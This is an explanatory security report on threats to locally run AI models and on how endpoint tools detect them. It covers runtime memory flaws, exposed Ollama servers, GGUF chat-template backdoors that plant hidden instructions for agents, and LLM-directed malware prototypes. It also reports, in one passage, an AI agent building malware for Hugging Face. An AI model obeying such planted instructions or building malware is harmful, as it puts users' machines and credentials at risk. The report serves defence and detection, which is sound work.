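Attackers have abused local models mainly by using model servers that their owners left open to the internet and by publishing model files with malicious additions. Researchers have also found serious flaws in runtimes and built malware that a language model directs. There is much less evidence of attackers using either against people's laptops and phones.

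The evidence is of three kinds. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers cause the harm on machines they control. A disclosed vulnerability is a publicly reported flaw, whether or not anyone has exploited it. In an observed attack, someone has targeted people or computers outside a research project, even if investigators know of no victim.

### Flaws in the runtime

Many local AI programs contain the same runtime, so one flaw in it can affect many of them. According to *Local AI Security Fragility*, by the security company Cyera, the runtime llama.cpp is inside Ollama, LM Studio, Jan, GPT4All and hundreds of smaller projects. Two Cyera researchers presented ten disclosed vulnerabilities in llama.cpp at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in August 2026. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) traces them to mistakes in how the software handles memory.

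Programmers who write in C and C++, as llama.cpp's developers do, have to reserve and release memory themselves. If they make a mistake, the program may write past the end of the space it reserved, or keep using space it has already released. Often it crashes, but if an attacker controls what is in that memory, the program may leak data or run the attacker's code.

If the loader has such a memory flaw, a malicious model file could take over the runtime, even though weights are only numbers. On a laptop, the runtime usually has all the permissions of the user's account. The attack could happen during loading, before the user types a prompt or approves a tool call. OSV's *CVE-2025-49847*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes an earlier vulnerability in which a malformed vocabulary in a model file could corrupt llama.cpp's memory during loading and possibly run code. The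 developers have since fixed it.

Tokarev and Itach also attacked two parts of llama.cpp in laboratory demonstrations. On Android, they ran their own code inside an app built on the project's official sample. The flaw occurs when one part of the app unloads the model while another is still using it, for example when the user leaves the chat screen. The attacker's code has only the app's permissions, but these let it read the app's private files and stored passwords.

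The researchers also attacked the server that comes with llama.cpp, which has an option to unload the model after a period of inactivity. A request that arrives at the wrong moment makes the server read memory it has already released. The researchers got data of their choosing into that memory in about 1 of every 100 attempts, but did not go on to take over the server.

This flaw has a severity score of 9.2 out of 10, but that score is a poor measure of the risk to a typical laptop user. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631*, the flaw affects only servers with the unloading option switched on, and only during a narrow window. The official record, VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which listed no exploitation as of 7 August. A program that contains llama.cpp is not necessarily exposed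 to all of llama.cpp's flaws, because some are in parts that the program never uses.

Fixes came slowly. Cyera reported its first llama.cpp flaw in July 2025, and the project closed several of the company's reports without a fix. On 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws were still unpatched, including those in the server. Tokarev and Itach published their own patches, and in August they still advised users to leave the unloading option off until they had checked that their version was safe. The project had replaced the Android sample in December 2025, but dozens of other projects had copied the old code, and each has to replace its own copy.

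The project handled a later flaw more smoothly. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports that the project released a fixed version on 24 November 2026, two days before the flaw became public. The flaw is in an optional component that spreads a model's work across several machines, which few laptop users would need. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) found no public exploit code for it and no entry in CISA's list of exploited flaws.

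### Servers open to the internet

Ollama doesn't require a password, so an owner who changes its default setting to reach it from another computer may open it to everyone. According to *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, an April 2026 analysis, a stranger can then run prompts at the owner's expense, delete models, or fill the disk with new ones. They can also create a model with their own hidden instructions, which the owner might never notice.

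Researchers count open servers by scanning the internet for computers that respond as Ollama does. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes 293 days of scanning with Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices. The scans found 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. Far fewer were open at any one time, since 36% appeared only once and most sightings were of the same group of about 23,000 hosts.

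Other counts use different methods. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports over 25,000 open Ollama servers, found through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The same search by the security group Cisco Talos had found 1,139 in September 2025. Some of the increase probably came from Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama, though the paper expresses doubt that this explains all of it.

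ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) reports Cyera's estimate that more than 300,000 Ollama servers are publicly accessible. The estimate comes from Cyera's May 2026 warning about "Bleeding Llama", a vulnerability that lets a stranger read parts of an open server's memory by sending it a malformed model file. Cyera's estimate is more than ten times as high as either the SentinelLABS or the Shodan figure, which suggest that tens of thousands of Ollama servers are reachable at any one time.

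It is also unclear how many of these servers are personal devices. SentinelLABS found 56% of the hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband, but a different way of sorting them put only 32% on telecom or residential networks. Many others run on rented machines in data centres. Internet scans also do not count laptops that can be reached only from a local network. A home router or company firewall usually blocks connections from the internet to a laptop, but if the owner has opened Ollama to other machines, people on the same office or café Wi-Fi may still be able to reach it.

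SentinelLABS also reports that 48% of the hosts advertise tool calling, which it considers the most serious risk. This figure shows only that the models can write tool calls. Without an agent to carry them out, a stranger gets back only text. The danger is greater if the owner has also exposed an agent or connected the model to private documents, but the figure does not show how many have done so.

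#### Attacks on open servers

Attackers look for these servers. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) reports 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026 against decoy AI servers run by the security company GreyNoise. Most of the activity was reconnaissance, so the number is a better measure of attackers' interest than of harm.

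*How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) describes a scan of about 4,500 hosts running eleven kinds of AI software. Fourteen hosts, all running a model server called LocalAI, showed signs of an attack observed in March and April 2026. The attackers had apparently used an automated tool to make the servers run code, then loaded a small Italian-language model to confirm that it had worked. They left obvious traces, which suggests that they were not very skilled.

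Fishbein also describes a criminal operation that sells subscriptions to other people's Ollama servers. The buyers get computing power and a model whose use nobody monitors, while the owners pay for the electricity. In the same scan, 59% of the llama.cpp servers were open to anyone. This figure covers only servers visible from the internet, so it does not mean that most people who run llama.cpp have exposed it.

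Keeping a server on loopback prevents these attacks, but not all others. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports a laboratory demonstration against NemoClaw, NVIDIA's agent software. The researchers used DNS rebinding, in which a website changes the address its name points to so that the visitor's browser connects to a private service. This let them reach Ollama and make a lasting change to the model's behaviour. NVIDIA patched the flaw in August 2026.

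### Tampered model files

A person who downloads a model has to trust whoever made the file. A malicious file can run code as soon as it loads if the format allows this or the loader has a flaw. Otherwise, it can do harm only if a person or an agent acts on what the model writes.

The main model file formats differ in what an attacker can put in them. Most programs based on llama.cpp use GGUF, which stores the weights, the settings and a chat template in one file. A chat template is a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. Safetensors files hold only the weights and a description of them, so the template comes separately.

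| Format | Can it run code when loaded? | Where can an attacker hide something? |
|---|---|---|
| Older PyTorch files in Python's "pickle" format | Yes, unless the loader restricts them | In the file's own code |
| Any model that comes with Python scripts | Yes, if the user allows the scripts to run | In the scripts |
| GGUF | Not by design, but a loader flaw could allow it | In the chat template, or after the weights |
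| Safetensors | Not by design | In the separate chat template |

In November 2026 the security company JFrog found an attack that used scripts bundled with models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes fake models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. One was disguised as a version of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model. If someone loaded it and allowed its scripts to run, they would have stolen that person's passwords and keys before the program read any weights. An AI agent had built the fake and tested it on its own machine, so the first secrets stolen were the agent's own. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

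#### The GGUF attacks of November 2026

A few days later, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported another observed attack. Düzgün had scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five, from two accounts, that contained malicious GGUF files. People had downloaded them 2,428 times. Düzgün refers to "victims" in the headline, but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person may download a file several times.

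An account called Mir2k published two "uncensored" models with a Windows trojan attached after the weights. Runtimes ignore anything there, so the models worked normally. Four days after uploading the first model, the account changed the chat templates so that both models began every answer with a command. If a user pasted the command into PowerShell, a Windows command shell, it would unpack and start the trojan. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the trojan could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. Copies downloaded before the change contain the trojan but not the command that starts it.

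The other account, timdedid, targeted agents. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the chat template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The chat window did not show this instruction. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent can run shell commands without the user's approval. The models had 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on almost any laptop, but models of that size may often fail to follow the instruction correctly. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its intended effect is unknown.

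In both cases, loading the file was not enough to infect a computer, and KIberblick notes that the number of infections is unknown. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus software did not flag the live files. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick found an identical copy of one timdedid model still available from Ollama's library, with 173 downloads.

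Researchers had described the template method before criminals used it. Fogel and colleagues' *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that changing a template takes only ordinary file-editing tools and no retraining. The method worked across a range of models in laboratory demonstrations. Düzgün says the tests covered 18 models and four runtimes.

Malicious files of this sort seem to be rare. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310, so Düzgün found about one malicious repository in 45,000. But the scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden data, so it could not have found a model whose developer had trained it to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company. Such a backdoor is in the weights, where it looks like any other numbers,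 and a safer file format does not remove it.

### Malware that uses a model on the victim's machine

Attackers often use programs that are already on a computer, because security software is less likely to flag them. Security researchers call this "living off the land". An attacker could use a local model in the same way, for instance to write code on the spot. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, treated this as a concern about future on-device models.

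The best-known example, PromptLock, is a laboratory demonstration. The security company ESET found it in August 2025 and reported it as ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, but it turned out to be a prototype from New York University. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the program contains plain-language prompts instead of ready-made malicious code. It sends these to a language model, which looks for valuable files, writes the code to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and drafts a ransom note. The code differs on every run, so security software cannot recognise it by comparing it with known samples.

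PromptLock works only if the attacker already has a program running on the computer with the user's permissions and if that program can reach a language model. The model can be on a different machine. According to *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, by the security company Splunk, the sample contacted an Ollama server at a fixed address, and Splunk's researchers had to redirect it to their own server.

Splunk's test shows why a typical laptop would have struggled to run the model. The sample used a model with about 21 billion parameters that takes up 13 GB of disk space. On a virtual Windows machine with 16 GB of memory, it responded so slowly that requests timed out, so the researchers extracted the prompts and submitted them by hand. With small corrections, the resulting code did encrypt their test files. Splunk considers it impractical for malware to download such a large model and thinks attackers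 would more likely use one already on the machine. It also suggests a model under 2 GB might be good enough.

In October 2025 the security company Dreadnode showed in a laboratory that a small model could direct an attack without an outside server. Clark's newsletter *Import AI 432* describes the demonstration, which used Microsoft's Phi-3-mini model and ONNX Runtime. The program had to find a badly configured Windows service, use it to gain administrator rights, and create a harmless file as proof. It succeeded, but only after its developer wrote special tools for the model and refined the prompt with help from a much stronger AI system.

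Dreadnode's program does not have to contact a remote server, so an attacker can avoid traffic that a network monitor might notice. But the program needs a computer that has a model and the hardware to run it. The developer used a gaming desktop and named Copilot+ PCs as the other suitable machines. Those PCs come with Phi Silica, a different Microsoft model from the one tested, so the demonstration does not show that malware could take control of the built-in model.

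Real malware has so far been able to use hosted models, which is easier than using one on the victim's device. LameHug, one of the malware families that Fishbein describes, has been observed in an attack, but it gets its instructions from a 32-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face hosts in a data centre. The timdedid files are closer to an observed attack that uses the victim's own model, but the attacker supplied the model and relied on the victim to install an agent.

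### Which harms are common, and which are specific to local models?

| What goes wrong | Evidence by late 2026 | Would it happen with a cloud model? |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers use an open model server | Observed attacks, with tens of thousands of servers open | Attackers steal account keys instead |
| A model file contains something malicious | Observed attacks, but few known files and an unknown number of victims | Rarely, because the provider chooses the model and template |
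| An attacker breaks in through a flaw in the runtime | Observed on 14 LocalAI servers; disclosed vulnerabilities and demonstrations for llama.cpp | Possible, but on the provider's computers |
| Malware gets its instructions from a model | Laboratory demonstrations with local models | Yes, in observed attacks |
| An agent obeys hidden instructions or makes a damaging mistake | Laboratory tests with small models | Yes |

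The most common problem in this record is also the easiest to avoid. Someone running a small model on a laptop only has to leave Ollama's default network setting unchanged. Malicious files are harder to avoid because a tampered model can work normally. The user can still prevent the harm that Düzgün found if they don't run commands that a model suggests and don't give an agent unrestricted access to a command shell.

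The record probably undercounts some harms more than others. Researchers can count open servers over the internet and search every public file on Hugging Face, but they have no similar way to count the laptops on which an agent deleted the wrong folder or emailed a document to a stranger. Prompt injection attacks on both local and cloud models may therefore be more common than the published cases suggest.

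Local models also have no provider who can fix security problems for their users. Fishbein found 647 account keys for cloud AI services in software submitted to a malware-scanning site. About 99.5% no longer worked, probably because the providers had searched the same site and cancelled the keys. A cloud provider can also patch its runtime once for all its customers. Nobody can cancel access to a stranger's open Ollama server or remove a tampered model from every laptop that has it, so each owner has to find and fix the problem.

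## What traces does a local model leave for security tools to find?

Companies usually look for AI use in their network traffic. A proxy server, which staff devices go through to reach the internet, records the sites they contact, and software compares those records with a catalogue of known services. Canale and Soulis report that Microsoft's product for this catalogues more than 31,000 applications, with categories for generative AI and MCP servers. The product cannot discover a service that is not in the catalogue.

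### Why network monitoring misses local models

A request to a local model never reaches the proxy. With a separate server such as Ollama, the request stays on a loopback connection, and with in-process hosting there is no connection. More sophisticated network monitoring doesn't help, because it also needs network traffic to analyze. For example, Canale and Soulis describe research that identifies the model or agent behind encrypted traffic from the size and timing of its packets.

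Some activity related to the model does cross the network. Someone has to download the weights, and Canale and Soulis's catalogue of AI services includes two download sites, Ollama's model library and Hugging Face. But a download happens only once, perhaps on a home connection, and people also use Hugging Face for other purposes. An agent that fetches a web page also creates traffic, but so would any other program. A security team has to look on the device to find the model itself.

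### Six layers of evidence on the device

Canale and Soulis divide the evidence on a computer into six layers. Each layer can contain a sign of a local model, though each sign can have an innocent explanation. They built Agent Detector, an open-source Windows tool that reads all six layers, normally once an hour.

| Layer | Possible sign of a local model | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Software identity: a program's name, folder and publisher | A program called ollama.exe is running | The company has approved Ollama for this user |
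| Runtime structure: command line, related processes, loaded libraries | A Python process has loaded ggml, the library that does llama.cpp's arithmetic | The program uses the same library to transcribe speech |
| Network: connections and open ports | A program is listening on port 11434, Ollama's default | A developer is testing other software on that port |
| Installation: installed programs, extensions and packages | Ollama is in the list of installed programs | Someone tried it once and never removed it |
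| Configuration and state: settings and stored data | The disk holds a weights file of several gigabytes, or an MCP configuration file | Chrome downloaded the weights by itself, or the MCP file belongs to an agent that uses a cloud model |
| History: records of past activity | Windows has a record of ollama.exe running last week | Ollama starts whenever the user logs in |

Only runtime structure and the network layer show what a program is doing now. The other traces mostly show what is on the computer or what someone used in the past.

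A program's name is easy to change, so its publisher's digital signature is better evidence of identity if the detector verifies it. An early version of Agent Detector read the publisher's name without verifying the signature. Anyone could have made a certificate in a vendor's name and signed a program with it, and the tool would have accepted the signature.

A loaded library is the most direct sign of a model running inside another program. Agent Detector recognises these libraries by name. To keep scans fast, it checks for them only in programs that already look suspicious and in general-purpose interpreters such as Python. An ordinary note-taking application with a built-in model could therefore escape inspection. Its developer could also compile the runtime into the application's main file, leaving no separate library to find.

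The open port is also only indirect evidence. For their tests, Canale and Soulis ran a simple web server on port 11434 to imitate Ollama, and Agent Detector reported it as a local model server. A user can also remove this sign by moving Ollama to another port. The port is still useful because the detector can list the programs connected to it, including any agent using Ollama at the time.

Configuration files are harder to interpret. Claude Desktop, Cursor and several other AI applications list their MCP servers in a file in the user's profile folder. This file shows that someone has set up an agent with tools, but not where its model runs. The OPENAI_BASE_URL setting can be more informative, because many agents send their requests to the address it contains. If that is the device's own address, 127.0.0.1, the agent probably uses a local model, though the program at that address could be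 forwarding requests to a cloud service.

Configuration folders can also remain after their software is uninstalled. On Canale's own workstation, Agent Detector found an .ollama folder although Ollama was no longer installed, and correctly labelled it a leftover. It mistook another folder, .copilot, for a leftover of GitHub's command-line coding agent. The code editor VS Code had begun using that folder for its own AI features, so Canale and Soulis stopped counting it as evidence of the command-line agent.

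Agent Detector checks for past activity by reading two records that Windows keeps of which programs have run and when. Reading them required administrator rights on the test computer. The records include the program's name but not the script it was running, so a home-made agent written in Python appears only as python.exe.

Canale and Soulis expect the six layers to apply to macOS and Linux too, although Linux keeps a weaker record of which programs have run. They have built and tested their tool only on Windows.

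### Processor and memory load

A model also uses a lot of memory and computing power while it runs. Canale and Soulis do not include this among their six layers. A 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight keeps about 2 GB of weights in memory. In most small models, the computer has to read nearly all of the weights to produce each token. At 20 tokens per second, that means:

2 GB × 20 per second = 40 GB read from memory per second

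Few office programs read from memory this fast for long. But ordinary monitoring tools usually record how much memory a program uses and how busy the processor is, not how fast the program reads from memory.

Processor load and memory use are not specific to AI. A game, a video editor or a large software build can keep a processor just as busy, and a browser with many open tabs can occupy several gigabytes of memory. Both measures can also understate what a model uses. If the model runs on the graphics processor or neural processing unit, the main processor may be nearly idle. llama.cpp normally lets the operating system read weights straight from the file as needed, so the system may count much of that memory as cached file data rather than the program's own. The load also drops between answers, so an occasional check could easily miss the model.

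Load is more useful once another sign has identified the runtime. If Ollama holds 3 GB of memory and its processor use jumps for ten seconds, something is probably using a model, which a list of installed programs wouldn't show. A similar jump from an unfamiliar program is only weak evidence of a model, but it is a reason to check which libraries the program has loaded.

### Splunk's rule for local model software

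A detection rule is a query that security software runs on the records it collects from many devices. Splunk has published a rule for finding local model software, *Windows Local LLM Framework Execution*, so anyone can read what it matches.

The rule uses the records that Windows computers create when a program starts. These can come from the EDR product CrowdStrike, from Windows' own security log or from Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool. Each record has to include the program's name, its full command line and the name of the program that started it.

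A record matches if it passes any of four tests. The first compares the program's name with a list of 11, including ollama.exe, lmstudio.exe and gpt4all.exe. The second checks the original name the developer stored inside the file, which stays the same if a user renames the file. The third searches the command line for folders such as "ollama" and words such as "huggingface", "langchain" and "transformers", which are associated with Python software for language models. The fourth checks whether the parent program is on the list, which catches other programs that Ollama starts.

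The rule then discards matches from about 50 everyday programs, including Chrome, Edge, Word and Notepad, presumably because opening a document or web page about Hugging Face may put that name on the command line. For each remaining match, the rule lists the device, user, command line and likely framework.

Splunk turns the rule off by default. If an administrator turns it on, it runs every hour and collects results for an analyst to examine but does not raise an alert.

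Many of the false positives Splunk warns about are correct identifications of software a company allows, such as Ollama run by a researcher or an approved application that includes a model framework. Splunk recommends recording the approved users and computers, then filtering them out.

Other matches would be wrong. The rule looks for the model application Jan by matching any command line that mentions a folder called "jan". On the computer of a person called Jan, it could match every program that opens a file in C:\Users\jan. A video player opening a file called transformers.mp4 would also match. Splunk warns that the rule might confuse a program called "janimation" with Jan, but this is less likely to be a problem because the published version compares whole program names, so that name alone would not match.

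The rule also misses some local models. If a user types "python summarise.py", the command line contains none of the words the rule looks for, even if the script loads a model with the Transformers library. The list of names leaves out llama-server.exe, the server program that comes with llama.cpp, so the rule finds it only if something else matches, such as a folder called "llama.cpp". But Windows records even a program that runs for a few seconds, so the rule can find one that an hourly scan would probably miss.

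### Microsoft Defender's inventory of agents

Microsoft's EDR product, Defender for Endpoint, looks for a fixed list of known agents. According to its documentation, quoted by Canale and Soulis, it identifies an agent when it observes the agent's process running. Microsoft says discovery starts automatically on Windows devices that have the required licence and use Defender as their active antivirus software. Each combination of user, device and agent type counts as one agent, so in Microsoft's example, a user who runs the coding agent Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop appears in the inventory once.

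The agents named in June 2026 were mostly coding tools and desktop assistants, such as Cursor and ChatGPT Desktop, that normally use cloud models. Only Ollama Desktop was a dedicated runtime for local models. Splunk's rule also covers LM Studio, GPT4All, Jan and some others that were not on the list.

Defender attaches much more context to each match than Splunk's rule does. Microsoft lists the agent's version and process, the device and user, when Defender first detected the agent, and any MCP servers Defender has detected. An analyst can also see whether the agent acts without asking for approval, and the process's integrity level, which limits what Windows lets it change on the system. Microsoft does not list which model the agent uses. Most agents let the user switch between a cloud model and a local one by changing a single setting, as Canale and Soulis point out, so an inventory entry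 for a coding agent may look the same in both cases.

Defender also maps what each agent could reach. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT Desktop on a device linked to an Amazon cloud account. The agent has no cloud permissions of its own, but it could use the account to reach stored files and an encryption key. An agent with a local model could reach the same files and key.

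The map shows what an agent could access, not what it has done. One of Microsoft's sample queries links agents to people through the device, so on a shared computer it would list everyone with credentials there, including people who had never opened the agent. Discovery does not raise alerts by itself, but Shteinberg says security teams can write their own, such as one for a new agent that acts without approval on a device linked to an administrator.

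The list of supported agents has grown quickly. Local discovery covered only OpenClaw, a personal agent that can run commands and edit files, when Microsoft (2026) announced it in May. On 2 June, Shteinberg reported support for more than 20 types on Windows and macOS, although the documentation from that month mentions only Windows. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site Dark Reading, says that administrators could find 60 types on Windows by November and that Microsoft was expanding this to 65.

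The June and November figures are not strictly comparable. ThreatRoundup attributes the 60 types to Windows working with several other Microsoft products, including Agent 365, the company's service for managing agents. Microsoft (2026) explains that Agent 365 combines detections from Defender, its identity service Entra and its device-management service Intune, but does not say how many types each one contributes. Adding more products to the list also cannot cover home-made agents, because a script that an employee wrote last week has no product name to add.

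### Which traces do three local models leave?

Ollama, Gemini Nano in Chrome and a model run by a short Python script can all do the same job, such as summarising a document, but they leave very different evidence. In this table, "empty" means that nothing in that layer distinguishes a computer with the model from one without it.

| Layer | Ollama on a laptop | Gemini Nano in Chrome | Model inside a Python script |
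|---|---|---|---|
| Software identity | ollama.exe and its publisher | Empty: only Chrome | Empty: only Python |
| Runtime structure | Ollama's processes | A Chrome helper process while the model runs | A loaded inference library, and perhaps a command shell |
| Network | A listener on port 11434 | Empty | Empty |
| Installation | An entry for Ollama | Empty: only Chrome's entry | Often empty, sometimes a Python package |
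| Configuration and state | The .ollama folder with its weights | A 4 GB weights file in Chrome's data folder | A weights file, possibly anywhere on the disk |
| History | Past runs of ollama.exe | Empty: only past runs of Chrome | Empty: only past runs of Python |

Ollama is the easiest to find because it can leave evidence in all six layers. The agent that uses it may be much harder to find. Canale and Soulis tested this with a script that connected to the imitation Ollama server while keeping a command shell open. Agent Detector flagged the script as a probable agent because it did both. If the script had connected only briefly between scans, the tool would have found the server but not the agent.

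Gemini Nano's weights file is the clearest evidence of the model, but it shows only that Chrome has downloaded it. Process launch logs may show when Chrome started the model, because Chromium normally states a helper process's purpose on its command line. Splunk's rule would not report this launch because it excludes all chrome.exe activity. Even a clear record of the launch would not show that the user had asked for anything, since Chrome's scam detection can also start the model.

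The Python script is the hardest to find. Canale and Soulis tested a similar home-made agent that contacted a cloud service, and it left only two traces: the connection to the service and the command shell. A script that runs the model itself makes no such connection, so the loaded library is the best evidence, but only while the script is running.

Agent Detector might then report the library without identifying the script as an agent. Canale and Soulis describe the tool as checking for command shells only in processes it has already linked to a model through a remote service, a setting or a local port. A script that edits files with its own code would not start a shell anyway.

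After the script finishes, the weights file may be the only trace left. The file can have any name and be in any folder, but a GGUF file always begins with the letters "GGUF", so a search of the whole disk could still find it. The search would also find every GGUF model downloaded but never used, and would miss weights in other formats.

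## How reliably can security tools tell an unapproved agent from ordinary software?

Most traces of a local model or an agent also have an innocent explanation, so a security tool can miss an agent or raise a false alarm about ordinary software. Canale and Soulis measured both errors in November 2026, in what appears to be the only controlled test so far. Their tool, Agent Detector, raised no false alarms and found every agent in most runs. But the test was small, and the tool scanned for each agent seconds after the agent started, when it was easiest to find.

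No tool can tell from a program's activity whether the company has approved it. Agent Detector checks what it finds against a list of allowed tools and services, so its main task is to recognise that a program is an agent. EDR software looks for attacks, but an unapproved agent is usually not attacking anything, because it does what its user asked, with the user's own permissions.

### The behavioural-twin argument

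Security software often catches unfamiliar malware by its behaviour, such as a document editor starting a command shell. Agents also seem to have a recognisable pattern, since many keep a connection open to a remote service and run commands between messages. A detector that looked for this pattern would not need a list of products, so it could also find home-made agents.

Canale and Soulis argue that such a detector cannot work on its own. They divide what a detector can observe about a program p into two parts:

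- β(p) is the program's behaviour: which processes it starts, what it does to files, and the number, duration, timing and volume of its connections.
- ι(p) is its identity: any text that names the software or the service it contacts, such as a product name, a publisher or a web address.

Names of general-purpose programs such as python.exe count as behaviour, because they show what kind of program is running but not which product it belongs to. Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). For example, a might be an agent that contacts a model service, while b is the same script contacting a public index of software packages. If a detector f uses only behaviour, it receives the same input for both programs and must give the same verdict:

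f(a) = f(b)

If the verdict is "agent", the detector raises a false alarm about b. If the verdict is "not an agent", it misses a.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the logic is trivial. How much it matters in practice depends on how closely ordinary software resembles an agent, and on a developer's computer the resemblance is often close. The command "npm install", which JavaScript developers routinely use, downloads packages over an encrypted connection and runs their setup scripts through a command shell. A code editor with a built-in terminal also keeps connections open while it runs shells.

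### Could timing separate agents from automation?

The argument applies in full only when ordinary software behaves exactly like an agent, and real automation rarely matches an agent in every detail. A model sends its answer piece by piece, and an agent tends to run its next command just after the answer ends. Canale and Soulis's definition of behaviour includes timing, so they accept that a more sophisticated behavioural detector might succeed where a simple one fails, though they have not tested one.

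Research suggests that AI systems can be identified from their encrypted traffic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues computed 176 statistics from the size, direction and timing of packets sent by ten open-weight models, several small enough to run on a laptop. The models differed in how fast they sent packets, how long they took to respond and how they streamed their answers. According to Canale and Soulis, the benchmark reports 97.7% balanced accuracy at identifying models, a measure that gives each model equal weight. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) used similar data to identify which agent had produced the traffic, with a score of 0.866 out of 1. But these scores are for telling AI systems apart, which is a different task from telling an agent from ordinary software such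 as an installer.

Agents also differ in their timing. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared the web requests of six browsing agents and found that ChatGPT's agent paused for very uneven lengths of time, while Gemini's was slow but regular. Akamai studied mouse activity on websites and often found gaps of two to three seconds while an agent decided what to do next. Its classifier sometimes mistook people for agents when they opened a page, clicked one link and left. On a personal device, a local model's timing would also depend on the hardware and what else was running.

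One available tool, Knostic's *AgentSonar*, scores each pair of program and web domain from 0 to 1 based on traffic patterns such as small packets, long-lived connections and an imbalance between incoming and outgoing data. It has no built-in list of AI services. Knostic publishes no accuracy figures, and users can mark high-scoring domains as noise. The tool monitors outbound traffic, so it would not normally detect a program that uses a model on the same machine.

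Other research tools read the text that a program exchanges with a model. *AgentSight* (2025) captures prompts and answers inside the program's encryption library, where they are still readable, and links each answer to commands that follow within a short time or contain the same file names. *AgentLoupe* (2026) also recognises model traffic from its decrypted content. The text is stronger evidence than timing, but the security team has to intercept what people write to get it. This method also depends on the program using encryption. Programs normally connect to Ollama over an unencrypted loopback connection, and a model inside an application has no connection, so these tools would need other ways to capture the text.

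### How Agent Detector combines behaviour and identity

Canale and Soulis take a simpler approach, which is to look up the identity of the service. Agent Detector's main rule for home-made agents has two conditions:

1. The process is connected to a language model. The evidence can be a connection to one of the AI services in the tool's catalogue, a connection to a port that local runtimes use, or a setting that directs the program to a model.
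2. The process has started a command shell or a script interpreter, either directly or through another process it started.

A process that meets both conditions counts as a probable agent, but meeting only one is not enough. A chat program meets the first because it contacts a model, but it only displays text. Running npm install meets the second but does not contact a model. Separate rules use the six layers of evidence on the device to recognise known products, MCP servers and inference libraries.

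The difficult part is identifying the service at the other end of an encrypted connection, because Windows lists the connection's IP address but not the service's name. When a program connects to a service by name, Windows looks up the address and briefly stores the result in its DNS cache. Agent Detector searches this cache to see which of the names in its catalogue recently matched the connection's address.

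This match is weak evidence if the service uses a content delivery network (CDN), because many unrelated websites may share the same addresses. Agent Detector therefore assigns low confidence to such a match unless the process has also started a shell. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses that only its own service uses, so a connection to one of them gives medium confidence without using the cache. The study counts an agent as detected if at least one finding reaches medium confidence, the level at which the tool can also notify the user.

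### The test

Canale and Soulis ran the test on one Windows 11 laptop, with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine ordinary workloads. The agents were short scripts that imitated the outward signs of an agent without using a model. Most contacted a real AI service every five seconds with an invalid key and sent a harmless command to a shell that stayed open. The AI components were an MCP server, a script that contacted a model but had no tools, and a process that loaded a library named like an inference runtime.

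Three of the ordinary workloads ran the same scripts as three of the agents but contacted two package indexes and a Microsoft business service. Five others were common developer tasks, such as running npm install and copying a code repository. In the last workload, a script ran the version-control program git after inheriting a setting that contained the address of an AI service.

Each case ran for 8 seconds before a 24-second observation period, in which Agent Detector scanned three times. Canale and Soulis compared it with three simpler detectors, which checked the running programs about once a second. They ran each case five times with ordinary user rights and five times with administrator rights. The table gives the results with ordinary user rights. An agent counts as found if the detector caught it in at least three of the five runs. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct,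 and recall is the share of agents found.

| Detector | What it looks for | Agents found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name matching | A program name from the catalogue | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | Undefined | 0 |
| Interpreter rule | A script interpreter with a connection on port 443 and a shell | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Any-program rule | Any program with a connection on port 443 and a shell | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
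| Agent Detector | A model service or other AI identity, combined with behaviour | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, as predicted, and also npm install. On the same laptop, the any-program rule flagged the code editor VS Code and the Windows desktop program Explorer, as well as a real coding agent. Name matching found the commercial agents installed on the laptop but missed all the synthetic agents because they ran under names such as python.exe.

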